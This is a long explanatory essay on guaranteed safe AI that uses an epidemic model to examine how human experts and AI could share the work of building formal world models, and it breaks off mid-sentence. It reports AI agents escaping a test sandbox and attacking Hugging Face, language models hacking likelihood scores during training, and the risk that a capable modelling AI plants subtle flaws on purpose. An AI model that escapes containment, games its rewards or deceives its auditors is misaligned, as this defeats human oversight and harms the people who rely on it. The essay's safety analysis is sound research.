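# Dividing the work of safety modelling between human scientists and AI

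## What a formal world model contains and who could build each part

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for showing by mathematical argument, rather than by testing alone, that an AI system will keep the risk of harm below a stated limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing covers only the conditions of the test. For example, if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while traffic stays the same. The estimate would no longer hold if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars as they got to know them better.

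The proposed alternative has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often a limit on the probability of harm. A verifier checks whether the system meets the safety specification according to the world model. In the best case, the verifier also produces a proof certificate, which is evidence that a small, trusted program can check mechanically. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that an adequate checker would take a few hundred lines of code. People who understand the checker could then rely on the proof even if nobody has read it or understands the AI system.

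A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the AI system has observed and done so far. A world model takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The set needs only one member if the modellers can attach probabilities to their uncertainty. If they cannot, which is usually called Knightian uncertainty, the set contains every distribution they are unwilling to rule out, and the verifier must account for all of them. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model, and the verifier computes or bounds that number. The definition does not require the AI system to be built in a particular way or to be interpretable, so the safety assessment depends heavily on the world model being right.

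### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of making a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Who or what could produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system | Nobody |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Machine learning |
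| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models. People test whether it gives enough credence to specific models that humans have made | Machine learning, including language models that write programs |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human domain experts have fully audited | People or AI as authors, experts as auditors |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Engineers by hand in well-understood settings, possibly AI with further checks |
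| 5 | None. The safety specification must hold in every possible world | Engineers by hand |

Level 3 matters most for the division of labour between people and machines. Its probabilistic causal model records which quantities influence which others, and with what probabilities. People can therefore use it to predict the effects of an intervention. If somebody sets one quantity by hand, everything downstream of it changes according to the equations and everything upstream stays the same. Experts examine the whole model at level 3, whereas at level 2 people compare a learned system with models they already trust. The definition of level 3 allows either people or machine learning to produce the model.

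One route to level 3 is to have language models write probabilistic programs, which use random steps to represent uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues think this could yield a model at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit the output, and they expect predictive accuracy to be a main difficulty. They doubt that people could write accurate enough models entirely by hand for an AI system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. A single system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the society around it.

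### Four tasks, and an epidemic

Building a level 3 model involves four tasks that the ranking does not separate. The first is choosing the model's structure, meaning which things, relations and assumptions to include. The second, formalization, is writing that informal description in a language with exact rules that a machine can check. The third, parameter fitting, is estimating the numbers from data once the structure is settled. The fourth is checking the model. A person or a machine could do any of these tasks, and ARIA, a British research agency, has funded a programme based on one way of dividing them between people and machines.

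For example, an AI system might advise a city of 1,000,000 people on restrictions, such as closing schools, during an outbreak of a new infectious disease. The danger is that its advice lets the hospitals overflow.

The simplest structure for this problem goes back to Kermack and McKendrick in 1927. Everyone is susceptible, infected or recovered, and any two people are as likely to meet as any other two. *Epidemic interventions* (Gog and Hollingsworth, 2021) lists further assumptions. People become infectious the moment they catch the disease, immunity lasts, and the infectious period follows an exponential distribution, so a person who has been ill for ten days is no more likely to recover tomorrow than one who fell ill today. The city also has no births, arrivals or departures. Data can count for or against each of these choices, but somebody has to think of the alternatives first. The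 model must also include the AI system's influence, most naturally through the rate of transmission, which restrictions lower.

Formalization turns the description into three differential equations, where S, I and R are the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people and N is the population:

- dS/dt = −βSI/N
- dI/dt = βSI/N − γI
- dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people whom one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. The factor S/N is the chance that a randomly chosen contact is still susceptible, which assumes even mixing. Even this seemingly trivial step can go wrong. If someone left out the division by N, the equations would still be mathematically valid, but they would describe an infection that spreads a million times too fast.

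Suppose that fitting the model to case counts and patient records gives β = 0.4 a day and γ = 0.2 a day. On average, an infected person then stays infectious for five days and, early in the outbreak, infects R0 = β/γ = 2 others. Early case numbers double about every three and a half days.

The height of the epidemic follows without solving the equations over time. Write s and i for the susceptible and infected shares of the population. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time altogether and gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0·s), which means that s + i − (ln s)/R0 keeps the same value throughout the epidemic. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so that value is 1. Infections peak when s = 1/R0, the point at which each infected person infects exactly one other. Substituting gives

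peak infected share = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

and for R0 = 2 this is about 15.3%, or 153,000 people infected at the same moment. Gog and Hollingsworth derive the formula in this way, and Gog took results of this kind to the British government's scientific advisers in February 2020.

Checking a model includes confirming the algebra, which a machine can do, and judging whether the equations match the verbal description and whether the description matches the city. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes the difference with the engineering terms verification (whether the builders built the system right) and validation (whether they built the right system). Modellers can also compare one model with another. Gog and Hollingsworth recommend keeping the simple model as a benchmark for elaborate simulations, since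 a large difference between their results indicates that some assumption in the elaborate one has a strong effect.

### The safety specification, and where its probability comes from

The safety specification for the city is that the number of infected people has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding what the hospitals can handle. Suppose the hospitals have 8,000 beds for these patients. *On COVID-19 Modelling* works through a case in which 5% of infected people need hospital care. At that rate, 8,000 beds are enough for 160,000 infected people at once, so the peak of 153,000 is just below the limit.

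The three equations contain no probability, though, so they give the same curve every time. Some of the probability has to come from chance events, such as whether an infected traveller meets anyone before recovering. With the rates above, the next event for a single early case is a new infection with probability 2/3 and recovery with probability 1/3. The probability q that the whole chain of infections dies out then satisfies q = 1/3 + (2/3)q², which gives q = 1/2, so half of all chains that start from a single case die out. Once thousands of people have the disease, these chance events largely average out.

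Uncertainty about the parameters matters more here. The peak passes 160,000 once R0 exceeds about 2.04, so a fitting error of roughly 2% is enough to violate the specification. Estimates made early in an epidemic are much less precise than that. Gog and Hollingsworth cite an early COVID-19 estimate of 2.7, with a 95% credible interval from 1.6 to 3.9. The formula gives peaks of 8% and 39% of the population for the two ends of that interval. At R0 = 3.9, the AI system's advice would have to cut transmission by nearly half from the outset to keep the peak under 160,000.

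Somebody also has to write the specification in formal language, and this is easier to get wrong than the equations. Here are two candidates:

- On every day, the probability that infections exceed the limit on that day is at most 1%.
- The probability that there is any day on which infections exceed the limit is at most 1%.

The two statements look alike, but only the lower one is the specification. Suppose that every possible course of the epidemic overwhelms the hospitals for exactly one day, and that this day is equally likely to be any of 100. The statement about each single day is then true, since the probability of overflow is exactly 1% on each day, but the hospitals are certain to overflow on one of them. A proof checker would still accept a valid proof of that statement.

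A faithful formalization is a formal statement that means the same thing as its informal source. A proof checker can accept a statement that isn't faithful, because it tests only whether a proof establishes the statement it is given. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, says that Lean, a widely used proof checker, can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, give a similar warning. The translation can be unfaithful whether a person or an AI system does it. Translation by an AI system is usually called autoformalization.

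### What the proof takes on trust

Suppose all of this goes well and the verifier certifies that the AI system's advice meets the specification. The certificate is about the three equations and the chosen probabilities for β and γ. It depends on every assumption in them, and depends heavily on some.

Neipel, Bauermann and colleagues (2020), in *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves*, let people differ in how easily they catch the disease and left the rest of the model unchanged. With R0 = 2.5, the peak is about 23% of the population in the uniform model, where everyone is equally susceptible. With strong variation in susceptibility it is 2.8%, because the most susceptible people catch the disease first and those who remain are harder to infect. For the city with R0 = 2, their formula gives a peak of 1.7%, or 17,000 people, compared with 153,000 in the uniform model. This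 example assumes extreme variation (the variance is ten times the square of the mean), so the size of the gap is not a forecast for any real city. Neipel and colleagues also found that the German case counts of early 2020 were compatible with scenarios ranging from a uniform population under effective restrictions to a very varied one in which restrictions did little. Those scenarios would justify quite different advice, and a good fit to the data is not enough to tell which one is right.

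A proof's trust base is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for its conclusion to be true of the world. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) divides it into four requirements: the checker must accept only genuine proofs, the logic must be free of contradiction, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must match the system that actually runs.

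Even the checker can have faults. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one in its trusted core that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). In September they fixed three more that allowed false statements to be proved, which OpenAI staff had found using the company's internal models. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from an untrusted source. An AI system whose safety is in question is an untrusted source. Running several independently written checkers helps, although one such checker, nanoda, shared one of the September faults.

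Still, the other parts of the trust base are probably more dangerous. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what its proof leaves out, including about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the correct behaviour of the hardware. It advises anyone worried about the proof to consider these assumptions before the logic or the proof checker. Kang and Kim give a recent example of a model that did not match the real system. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The tests of that environment had treated its package registry as a channel for downloading software, but the agents could also make the registry send requests to other servers. Even a valid proof of safety based on the testers' description would not have prevented the escape.

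Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit (critics reply that for many real systems no adequate model is in reach). They also show how to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For the city, a daily ε of 0.1% leaves a guarantee of only about 90% after 100 days. Staying within the 1% limit would require an ε of about 0.01%, and even that would leave no room for chance or uncertain parameters. People have to judge ε from what they know about epidemics and about the model, because the equations do not supply it.

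That judgement takes time. An epidemiologist can keep three equations, two parameters and a handful of assumptions in mind. A model fit for setting policy would also need age groups, households, districts and differences in vulnerability, and at level 3 experts must audit all of it, whoever wrote it. The division of labour depends on how large a model can grow before the people qualified to read it run out of time, and on how often a changed meaning, like the one in the statement about single days, gets past both the checker and the expert.

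## The case for experts choosing the model and AI doing the rest

David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is largely responsible for the proposal that experts should decide what a world model contains while AI does the laborious work around that decision. Dalrymple, who publishes online as davidad, sketched it in a 2022 blog post and turned it into Safeguarded AI, a research programme at ARIA, in 2024. The programme has since moved its applied work away from the physical world and towards proving that software is correct, so the original division of labour has been tested little in practice.

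### The Open Agency Architecture

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad proposed a design for an AI system powerful enough to protect humanity from dangerous AI without itself causing a catastrophe. The design separates three jobs: learning how the world works and what people want, planning with that knowledge, and acting in real time. Several AI services, which he called modellers, would write the world model in formal language, drawing on human ideas and real-world data. People would review their work much as programmers review each other's code.

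So even in this first version, the AI wrote the draft and the experts exercised control by being able to reject it. Nate Soares, another researcher on AI risk, summarised the plan differently in a comment under the post. In his version, people make a "herculean effort" to build the model themselves, from quantum chemistry at the bottom to strawberries on a plate at the top. Both versions require a group of people to understand the finished model as fully as scientists understand existing science. The plan's Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that such a model could also be accurate enough for the task.

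davidad thought experts could choose the model because the modelling would mostly consolidate science that people already understand. He saw writing it in formal language as the hard part, and doubted people could do that without help. He thought people could more realistically review formal text at scale, and cited Google, where he said at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code. If a learning system found patterns that nobody could understand, the modellers would leave them out. He considered this acceptable for world models but not for policies, since anyone can learn the rules of a game like Go, but the best way to play it is beyond human understanding.

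Leaving things out makes a model less accurate. The plan compensates by using sets of probability distributions, which are wider where knowledge is poor. If the set is too narrow, it may contain nothing close to reality, and if it is too wide, no useful policy will pass. Soares thought that much of the plan's difficulty lay in this balance, and that if the idea worked at all, somebody should be able to demonstrate it in a much smaller example.

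*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple (davidad) proofread, gives a fuller account. In this plan, language models close to artificial general intelligence build the model, and people check it line by line. The model would grow through small changes, each of which a single expert in the field could understand completely. The source material would be some 2 million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information. Dalrymple expected this to be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, but cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The most ambitious schedule called for small research projects in 2023, commitments from AI companies by 2025 (2028 at the latest), and an international consortium building the system by 2029.

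Several readers of Kolly and Segerie found this far too optimistic. One thought the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6. Another, who had worked for years on quantum chemistry simulations, wrote that simulating even a cube of material one nanometre across can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days. A third replied that the world model was meant to be a coarse outline of the world, not a simulation. This answers part of the objection, but it leaves open how coarse the outline can safely be.

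davidad also argued that if one of his hypotheses was false, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. That seems right if the experts cannot understand the model or the verifier cannot find a proof, because everyone would see the failure. It is less convincing if the experts understand the model, approve it and are wrong about the world.

### How the 2024 workflow builds a model

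Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, applied the idea to one use of AI at a time, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. The workflow runs as follows:

1. Developers copy a general-purpose AI model several times and train each copy for a different job.
2. One copy discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and proposes changes to the safety specification.
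3. Another copy discusses the system with groups of trusted experts and proposes changes to the world model. Further copies do the same from scientific papers and from data.
4. Each proposed change, or patch, enters a version control system like those that programmers use to track changes to code. People audit every patch.
5. A separate AI searches for a proof that the autonomous system meets the specification in every environment the model allows. Further training makes the autonomous system easier to verify.
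6. A proof checker, itself formally verified, examines the certificate. Deployment goes ahead only if it accepts.

In the epidemic example, an expert might tell the modelling AI that a single transmission rate β gives no way to work out what closing schools would do. The AI could answer with a patch that splits the city into children (group 1) and adults (group 2) and replaces β with four rates, one for each pairing of groups:

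- dS₁/dt = −S₁(β₁₁I₁ + β₁₂I₂)/N
- dS₂/dt = −S₂(β₂₁I₁ + β₂₂I₂)/N

A machine can check part of this. If all four rates equal β, the two equations should add up to the original equation for S, and they do.

Suppose a fifth of the city's people are children. Suppose also that, early in the outbreak, an infected child infects 1.2 other children and 1.6 adults on average, and an infected adult infects 0.4 children and 1.2 adults. One infected child and two infected adults then infect two children and four adults, so infections double with each round of transmission, as they did in the simpler model. If closing schools halves transmission among children, the growth factor falls from 2 to about 1.75.

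An epidemiologist reviewing the patch might ask where the children go when the schools close. If they spend more time with adults, and transmission between the two groups rises by a quarter in both directions, the growth factor is about 1.94 and the closure achieves almost nothing. The AI had translated the expert's remark correctly, and no check of the algebra would have raised this question. It takes knowledge of how families behave, and human review is there to supply that knowledge. (A capable AI might think of it too.)

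This kind of review requires a language that experts can read and a machine can check. Dalrymple wanted people without mathematical training to be able to use it, and he wanted it to connect models from different fields. A lockdown, for example, changes both the course of an epidemic and the demand for electricity. Because no fixed vocabulary would cover every application, the programme looked for a general framework in which specialists could define their own. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects working towards it.

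Readability was a concern because the original plan's mathematics of sets of distributions drew on infra-Bayesianism. According to Kolly and Segerie, the theory's co-creator Vanessa Kosoy estimated that only three people in the world fully understood it. An epidemiologist cannot audit a model written in that form. Better software could hide most of the theory, but the reviewers would then have to trust the software to display the model correctly.

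### Why the modelling AI was to be weaker than the proof-searching AI

Dalrymple's diagram of the workflow limits the modelling AIs to roughly human level but allows the AI that searches for proofs to be far more capable, because only people can check a model, while a small program can check a proof.

The formula for the height of the epidemic shows how this works for proofs. The formula holds because s + i − (ln s)/R0 never changes. Finding that quantity takes some insight, but checking it takes one line of calculus. The sum s + i falls at the rate γi and −(ln s)/R0 rises at the same rate, so the two changes cancel. The check is equally reliable whether a student or a superhuman AI found the quantity. Dalrymple wanted to use powerful AI whose workings nobody understands for this kind of search. If such an AI makes a mistake, the checker rejects the certificate and the developers lose some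 computing time.

A world model has no equivalent test. Data can rule out some models but, as the German case counts showed, very different models can fit the same data. Dalrymple calls the model a "root of trust" for the whole certification and concludes that teams of people must audit it. An AI much more capable than its auditors could write a model with a flaw too subtle for them to notice, by accident or on purpose. If the AI has roughly human ability, other experts have a fair chance of finding its mistakes, as they would with a colleague's. Dalrymple had already warned reviewers that they had to understand the formal text itself and not rely on a language model's explanation of it, which might be untrue.

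The modelling AI could also be dangerous, since people would be using it before any of the safeguards existed. Kolly and Segerie hoped for help from AI that was almost general "but not yet too dangerous", but they were unsure that any such AI would exist for long. They thought the modelling would take more ability than publishing papers at leading machine-learning conferences, and that an AI able to publish there could start to improve itself. If they were right, an AI good enough to write the model would already be capable of self-improvement, which the "not yet too dangerous" limit was supposed to rule out.

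The limit also doesn't stop a powerful search for policies that satisfy the specification from finding whatever the model overlooks, a concern Soares raised about the 2022 plan. In the city, the limit of 160,000 infections assumes that 5% of infected people need a hospital bed. Suppose the search finds a policy that keeps infections below 120,000 but concentrates them among older people, so that 8% need a bed. The certificate is still valid, but up to 9,600 patients need a bed at the peak, and the hospitals have only 8,000.

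The plan addresses this problem by making the set of models wide enough that at least one of them reveals the harm. The proof would then fail, because it has to hold for every model in the set. But someone must first think to include a model in which severity depends on age, as most epidemiologists would in this case. The proposal is strongest where experts already know the main ways a model can go wrong.

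### What the AI would do

Most of the tasks Dalrymple lists for the modelling AI fit the simple description in which experts choose the model and AI assists. The epidemic provides an example of each task.

| Task for the AI | Example from the epidemic | Who settles the structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extract parameters from spreadsheets, technical drawings and charts | Find the average length of infection in patient records | Experts |
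| Clean the data | Correct a day on which a laboratory reported a whole week's cases | Experts, although the AI judges which data are plausible |
| Update probabilities as data arrive (Bayesian updating) | Revise the estimates of β and γ each day | Experts |
| Propose how to fill a combination of models with data | Connect infections to hospital admissions | Experts and AI together |
| Extract models from scientific papers | Formalize a published model with age groups | The papers' authors, although the AI may select the paper |
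| Conjecture models from data alone | Propose new equations that fit the case counts | AI, subject to review |

The AI would also discuss parts of the model with people, and possibly with other AIs, in threads like those programmers use to review code.

When AI conjectures models from data alone, the AI chooses the structure and the expert approves or rejects it, so the simple description of experts choosing the model does not fit. A later revision of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) had the AI conjecture a distribution over models, meaning several candidate structures with a probability for each. This would be an improvement for an epidemic, because an AI given the German data could keep both the uniform population and the varied one as possibilities instead of settling on whichever fitted slightly better. But the probabilities would depend on how plausible each structure seemed before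 the data came in, and the AI would make that judgement too.

The programme therefore divides the work less strictly than the usual summary suggests. Experts can veto any part of the model, and they also supply much of its structure, either in conversation or through papers they have already published. A veto gives them less control than choosing the model would, because they may never think of alternatives that the AI did not propose.

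### Problems that are known in principle

The programme tried to reduce this difficulty by choosing its applications selectively. One of Dalrymple's criteria was that a problem should be "known in principle", meaning that scientists should already agree, at least informally, on how the system works and be able to measure it in enough detail. The remaining difficulty should be that the system has very many parts or, less ideally, that calculating its behaviour takes too long. Other criteria excluded systems in which tiny initial differences lead to completely different outcomes, and required an existing method to compare the new one with.

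An electricity grid fits the criteria well. Engineers know the physics of power lines and can measure voltages and flows, but a national grid has too many components for anyone to model comfortably by hand. In such cases, experts can confidently state the structure of each part while AI handles the large number of parts. Under the criteria, the problem should also come in increasing sizes, from almost trivial to larger than anyone can manage today, so that a team can test its methods on small versions first.

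Infectious disease, one of the candidate applications, fits less well. Epidemiologists agree on the general mechanism of transmission, but for a new disease they may not know how much people differ in susceptibility, and the city's peak depended heavily on that assumption. A disease with decades of records, such as seasonal influenza, would fit better.

Dalrymple also acknowledged that in areas such as crime, even a completely transparent model can contain bias in its structure as well as its parameters, "in hard-to-notice ways". Experts can share blind spots, so having more of them audit the model would not necessarily help. The criteria therefore included data free of systematic bias or a plan for dealing with it. Together, these conditions make the proposal more defensible but considerably narrower. It covers systems whose parts experts understand well, which excludes many of the systems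 in which advanced AI will act.

### The programme changes course

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's total funding at £59 million. The programme began with three strands: machine learning, applications, and tools for writing and checking models. The machine-learning strand was to give £18 million to a single non-profit, which would train the specialised AI for modelling, proof search and control. According to ARIA, up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

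ARIA cancelled the strand in November 2025, before choosing a winner, and moved the £18 million to the tools instead. In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help, and that more likely than not he would have selected no team.

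This decision was about who should train the AI and left open who should choose a model's structure, but it weakened one of the original safeguards. A programme that uses whatever the leading companies release has much less control over how capable its modelling AI is than an organisation that trains its own.

Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026. It aims for tools that let a small human team direct and audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. Ammann writes that as machines take over the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people should focus on these. The tools would help by showing reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

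People audited every patch in the 2024 workflow. In the 2026 version, the software flags the decisions that need human judgement and keeps the rest readable enough for a thorough review. This is probably unavoidable if agents produce far more than people can read, but it gives the software a large influence over what the experts notice.

The limit of roughly human ability is also gone. Ammann's thesis assumes that AI agents can help a great deal without being trusted blindly, though she adds that how much they can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. One of her open questions is whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, and the original limit was meant to reduce dependence on that.

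ARIA also changed the applications, dropping the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as energy networks and moving the focus to cybersecurity. The first phase was meant to lead to a demonstration that companies could deploy powerful AI inside a verified system instead of releasing it as a general chatbot. ARIA concluded that this had come too late, because high-risk AI was already openly available. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are correct, including AI-agent containment systems and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised a further round, offering each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, with a deadline of 31 October 2026.

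Ammann made the case for this work in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. The proof for the seL4 kernel's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, which is much too slow for most critical software, but AI could speed this up. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, though only 27% in another. The funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and at the end of each cycle an independent group attacks what they have built.

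Software is also easier to capture in a world model than a city is. ARIA argues in its call for proposals that the ways of attacking a computer purely by sending it data are bounded. Nobody can say the same of the ways an epidemic might depart from a model. Designers of programming languages and processors have already written down most of the rules a model needs. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be good evidence that AI can write proofs at scale, but weaker evidence that experts and AI can build sound models of the physical world together. Ammann concedes in her letter that even for software, getting the specification and assumptions right "remains genuinely hard". In her thesis, she treats epidemiology, climate science and similar fields as problems for later. Because their causal structure is uncertain, she suggests that verification there may have to aim at consistency rather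 than correctness.

The original idea got a partial trial. Nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, received funding for the first phase of applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Under the 2024 thesis, teams in this phase were to find out what users needed and draft models by hand, because the AI tools did not exist yet. One team, SAILS, works on the supply of medicines. ARIA reports that SAILS interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and is now testing possible uses with industrial partners.

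That much expert knowledge suggests that choosing a structure takes a lot of work before any AI is involved. ARIA gives no figures for the accuracy of the SAILS models or the hours experts spent on them. All the first-phase projects will run to their planned end, and a few may receive extensions. ARIA has no plans to run the second phase, which would have shown whether AI could take over the formalization and fitting while experts kept control of the structure.

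## The case for letting AI choose the model structure as well

The rival view is that AI should invent the models and experts should judge and test them. It builds on the work of Dalrymple and colleagues, who doubt that people could model something like the world economy accurately enough by hand. If experts must supply the structure, the model can contain only what they think of and have time to write down.

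Experts may also search less widely than the task requires. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, argue that scientists often design their software by intuition or convenience because they don't have time to write and try the alternatives systematically. In the city, an epidemiologist who starts from the three standard equations out of habit might never fit the version with varied susceptibility, whose peak is a ninth as high.

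Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways for AI to take over this work. A language model can write the world model as a program, or a learning system can infer a probability distribution over many possible theories from data.

### Language models that write probabilistic programs

For the epidemic, a probabilistic program might draw β and γ at random from plausible ranges, run the three equations forward, and turn infections into daily case counts by assuming that doctors detect about a third of them. Each run produces a simulated epidemic. General-purpose inference software uses the real case counts to find the values of β and γ that could have produced them. The same software can fit almost any such program, so a language model can change the structure by rewriting a few lines and leave the fitting to the software.

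*Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) gave an early demonstration with a system called BoxLM. GPT-4 read a description of a dataset and proposed several programs. Standard software fitted them and estimated how well each would predict data points left out of the fitting. GPT-4 then read the scores, criticised the best programs in plain English, and used the criticism to write the next batch.

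Li and colleagues compared BoxLM's results with programs written by human experts for four datasets, which covered exam coaching, dugong growth, deaths after heart surgery and peregrine falcon numbers in part of France. They used three versions of each dataset: the real data, simulated data, and simulated data without any description of what the numbers meant. The simulated versions reduced the risk that GPT-4 was repeating a published answer from memory. BoxLM matched the experts in 9 of the 12 cases.

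Two of the three failures involved the falcons. When the data were labelled as a bird population, GPT-4 chose the standard equation for a population growing towards a ceiling, which cannot reproduce the decline at the start of the record. Without the labels, it chose a fourth-degree polynomial and did about as well as the expert program. But a polynomial has no terms for births or deaths, so it would not help predict the effect of a conservation measure. In the heart-surgery data, the labels helped. Without them, GPT-4 missed the grouping by hospital that the expert had used and did much worse.

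Later work found other weaknesses. *RefineStat* (2025) reports that language models often make semantic errors when simply asked to write a statistical program. *AutoStan* (2026) describes a coding agent that improved its programs using only their predictive scores on a fixed test set. On one dataset, its best program scored slightly better than the oracle, a reference model that should be about as good as possible. This suggests that the agent had slightly overfitted the test set.

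A larger problem arises when the score is also the reward in training. The score is usually the probability that the program assigned to the observed data. For a fair comparison, the probabilities of all possible datasets must add up to 1, so that a program can make one dataset more probable only by making others less so. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, trained language models by reinforcement learning to write such programs. In both training runs, the models learned within the first few steps to write programs that broke this rule. For example, a program that multiplied every probability by 1,000 would outscore a valid one without fitting the data any better. Karwowski and colleagues proved that a suitably restricted programming language makes this kind of exploit impossible, and their checkers rejected every type the models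 had found. This problem therefore looks solvable, but it shows that developers can't assume a program fits the data well just because a trained model wrote it and it scored highly.

The program can describe a single situation rather than the whole world. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses language models to write a new probabilistic program for each situation, as a theory of how people reason about unfamiliar circumstances. A safety team could do something similar for each proposed use of an AI system, although somebody would still have to decide what to leave out of each model.

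### A probability distribution over theories

The other approach keeps several structures in play. It gives each theory T a prior probability, usually higher for simpler theories, and updates it on the data D by Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) · P(T) / P(D)

Here P(D | T) is the probability of the data under the theory, averaged over the parameter values that the theory allows. A theory with many adjustable parameters can fit many different datasets, so it tends to give each one less probability. This penalises unnecessary complexity without a separate rule.

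Suppose the uniform-population model starts with a probability of 80% and the varied-population model with 20%. If the early case counts fit both equally well, these probabilities do not change. If the counts after the first restrictions are then five times as probable under the varied model, its probability rises to (0.2 × 5)/(0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1), or about 56%. Now suppose a policy is perfectly safe if the population is varied but certain to overwhelm the hospitals if it is uniform. A verifier that used only the more probable model would approve the policy, while one that used the whole distribution would find a 44% risk and reject it.

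This is the main attraction for Dalrymple and colleagues, who note that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. But there are far too many possible theories to do the calculation exactly. One approximation, the generative flow network, is a neural network that assembles theories piece by piece. It learns to produce theories roughly in proportion to their probability, so a thousand samples give a rough picture of the distribution. Another, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a population of candidate theories, reweights them as data arrive, copies the successful ones and drops the rest. Both become more accurate with more computation.

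These methods also work with programs written by language models. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose and revise candidate programs while a sequential Monte Carlo algorithm weighted them by how well they explained the data.

Experts would test the result as they would at level 2 of the ranking, for example by checking what probability the system gives to an age-structured model of the epidemic. If they find that model plausible and the system gives it a probability of one in a billion, something has gone wrong. This check takes far less work than writing the full world model, but it can only test for theories the experts already have in mind. The distribution has a similar gap, since Bayes' rule cannot give any probability to a theory missing from the candidates.

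### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has taken this approach furthest. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory of Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probability of any meaningful statement by approximating a Bayesian distribution over causal models of the world. Experts would not write these models or approve them one by one, and might never see a complete one.

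The system would first separate facts from claims. Suppose a paper states that immunity to the new disease lasts. The system records as a fact only that the paper made this claim, in a particular journal on a particular date. It treats whether immunity lasts as an unknown, and estimates the probability that it does from all the evidence that lasting immunity would help to explain. A paper's content enters as fact only if it is a direct measurement, a proof or the output of a computation. In Dalrymple's 2024 workflow, an AI would turn the paper's claim into a patch for an expert to approve, whereas Scientist AI would weigh the claim against rival explanations.

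A neural network called the Predictor would then learn to give probabilities. A second component, the Explainer, would suggest intermediate statements relevant to a question, such as "people who recovered in March are falling ill again". The Predictor would judge how likely each statement is and average over the possibilities. Users could read the statements as an explanation of the answer.

Before releasing an answer, the system would use the Predictor to estimate how much the release itself would raise the risk of a harm that people have specified. It would measure the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If releasing some advice raised the chance of overflowing hospitals from 1% to 3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, and with a threshold of 0.5 the system would withhold the advice. This assumes that withholding advice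 is the cautious option, which it may not be in an epidemic. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis.

Training would never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. It would therefore have no incentive to shade a forecast of the epidemic in order to bring about a particular policy. The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above a set limit even with the safeguard in place:

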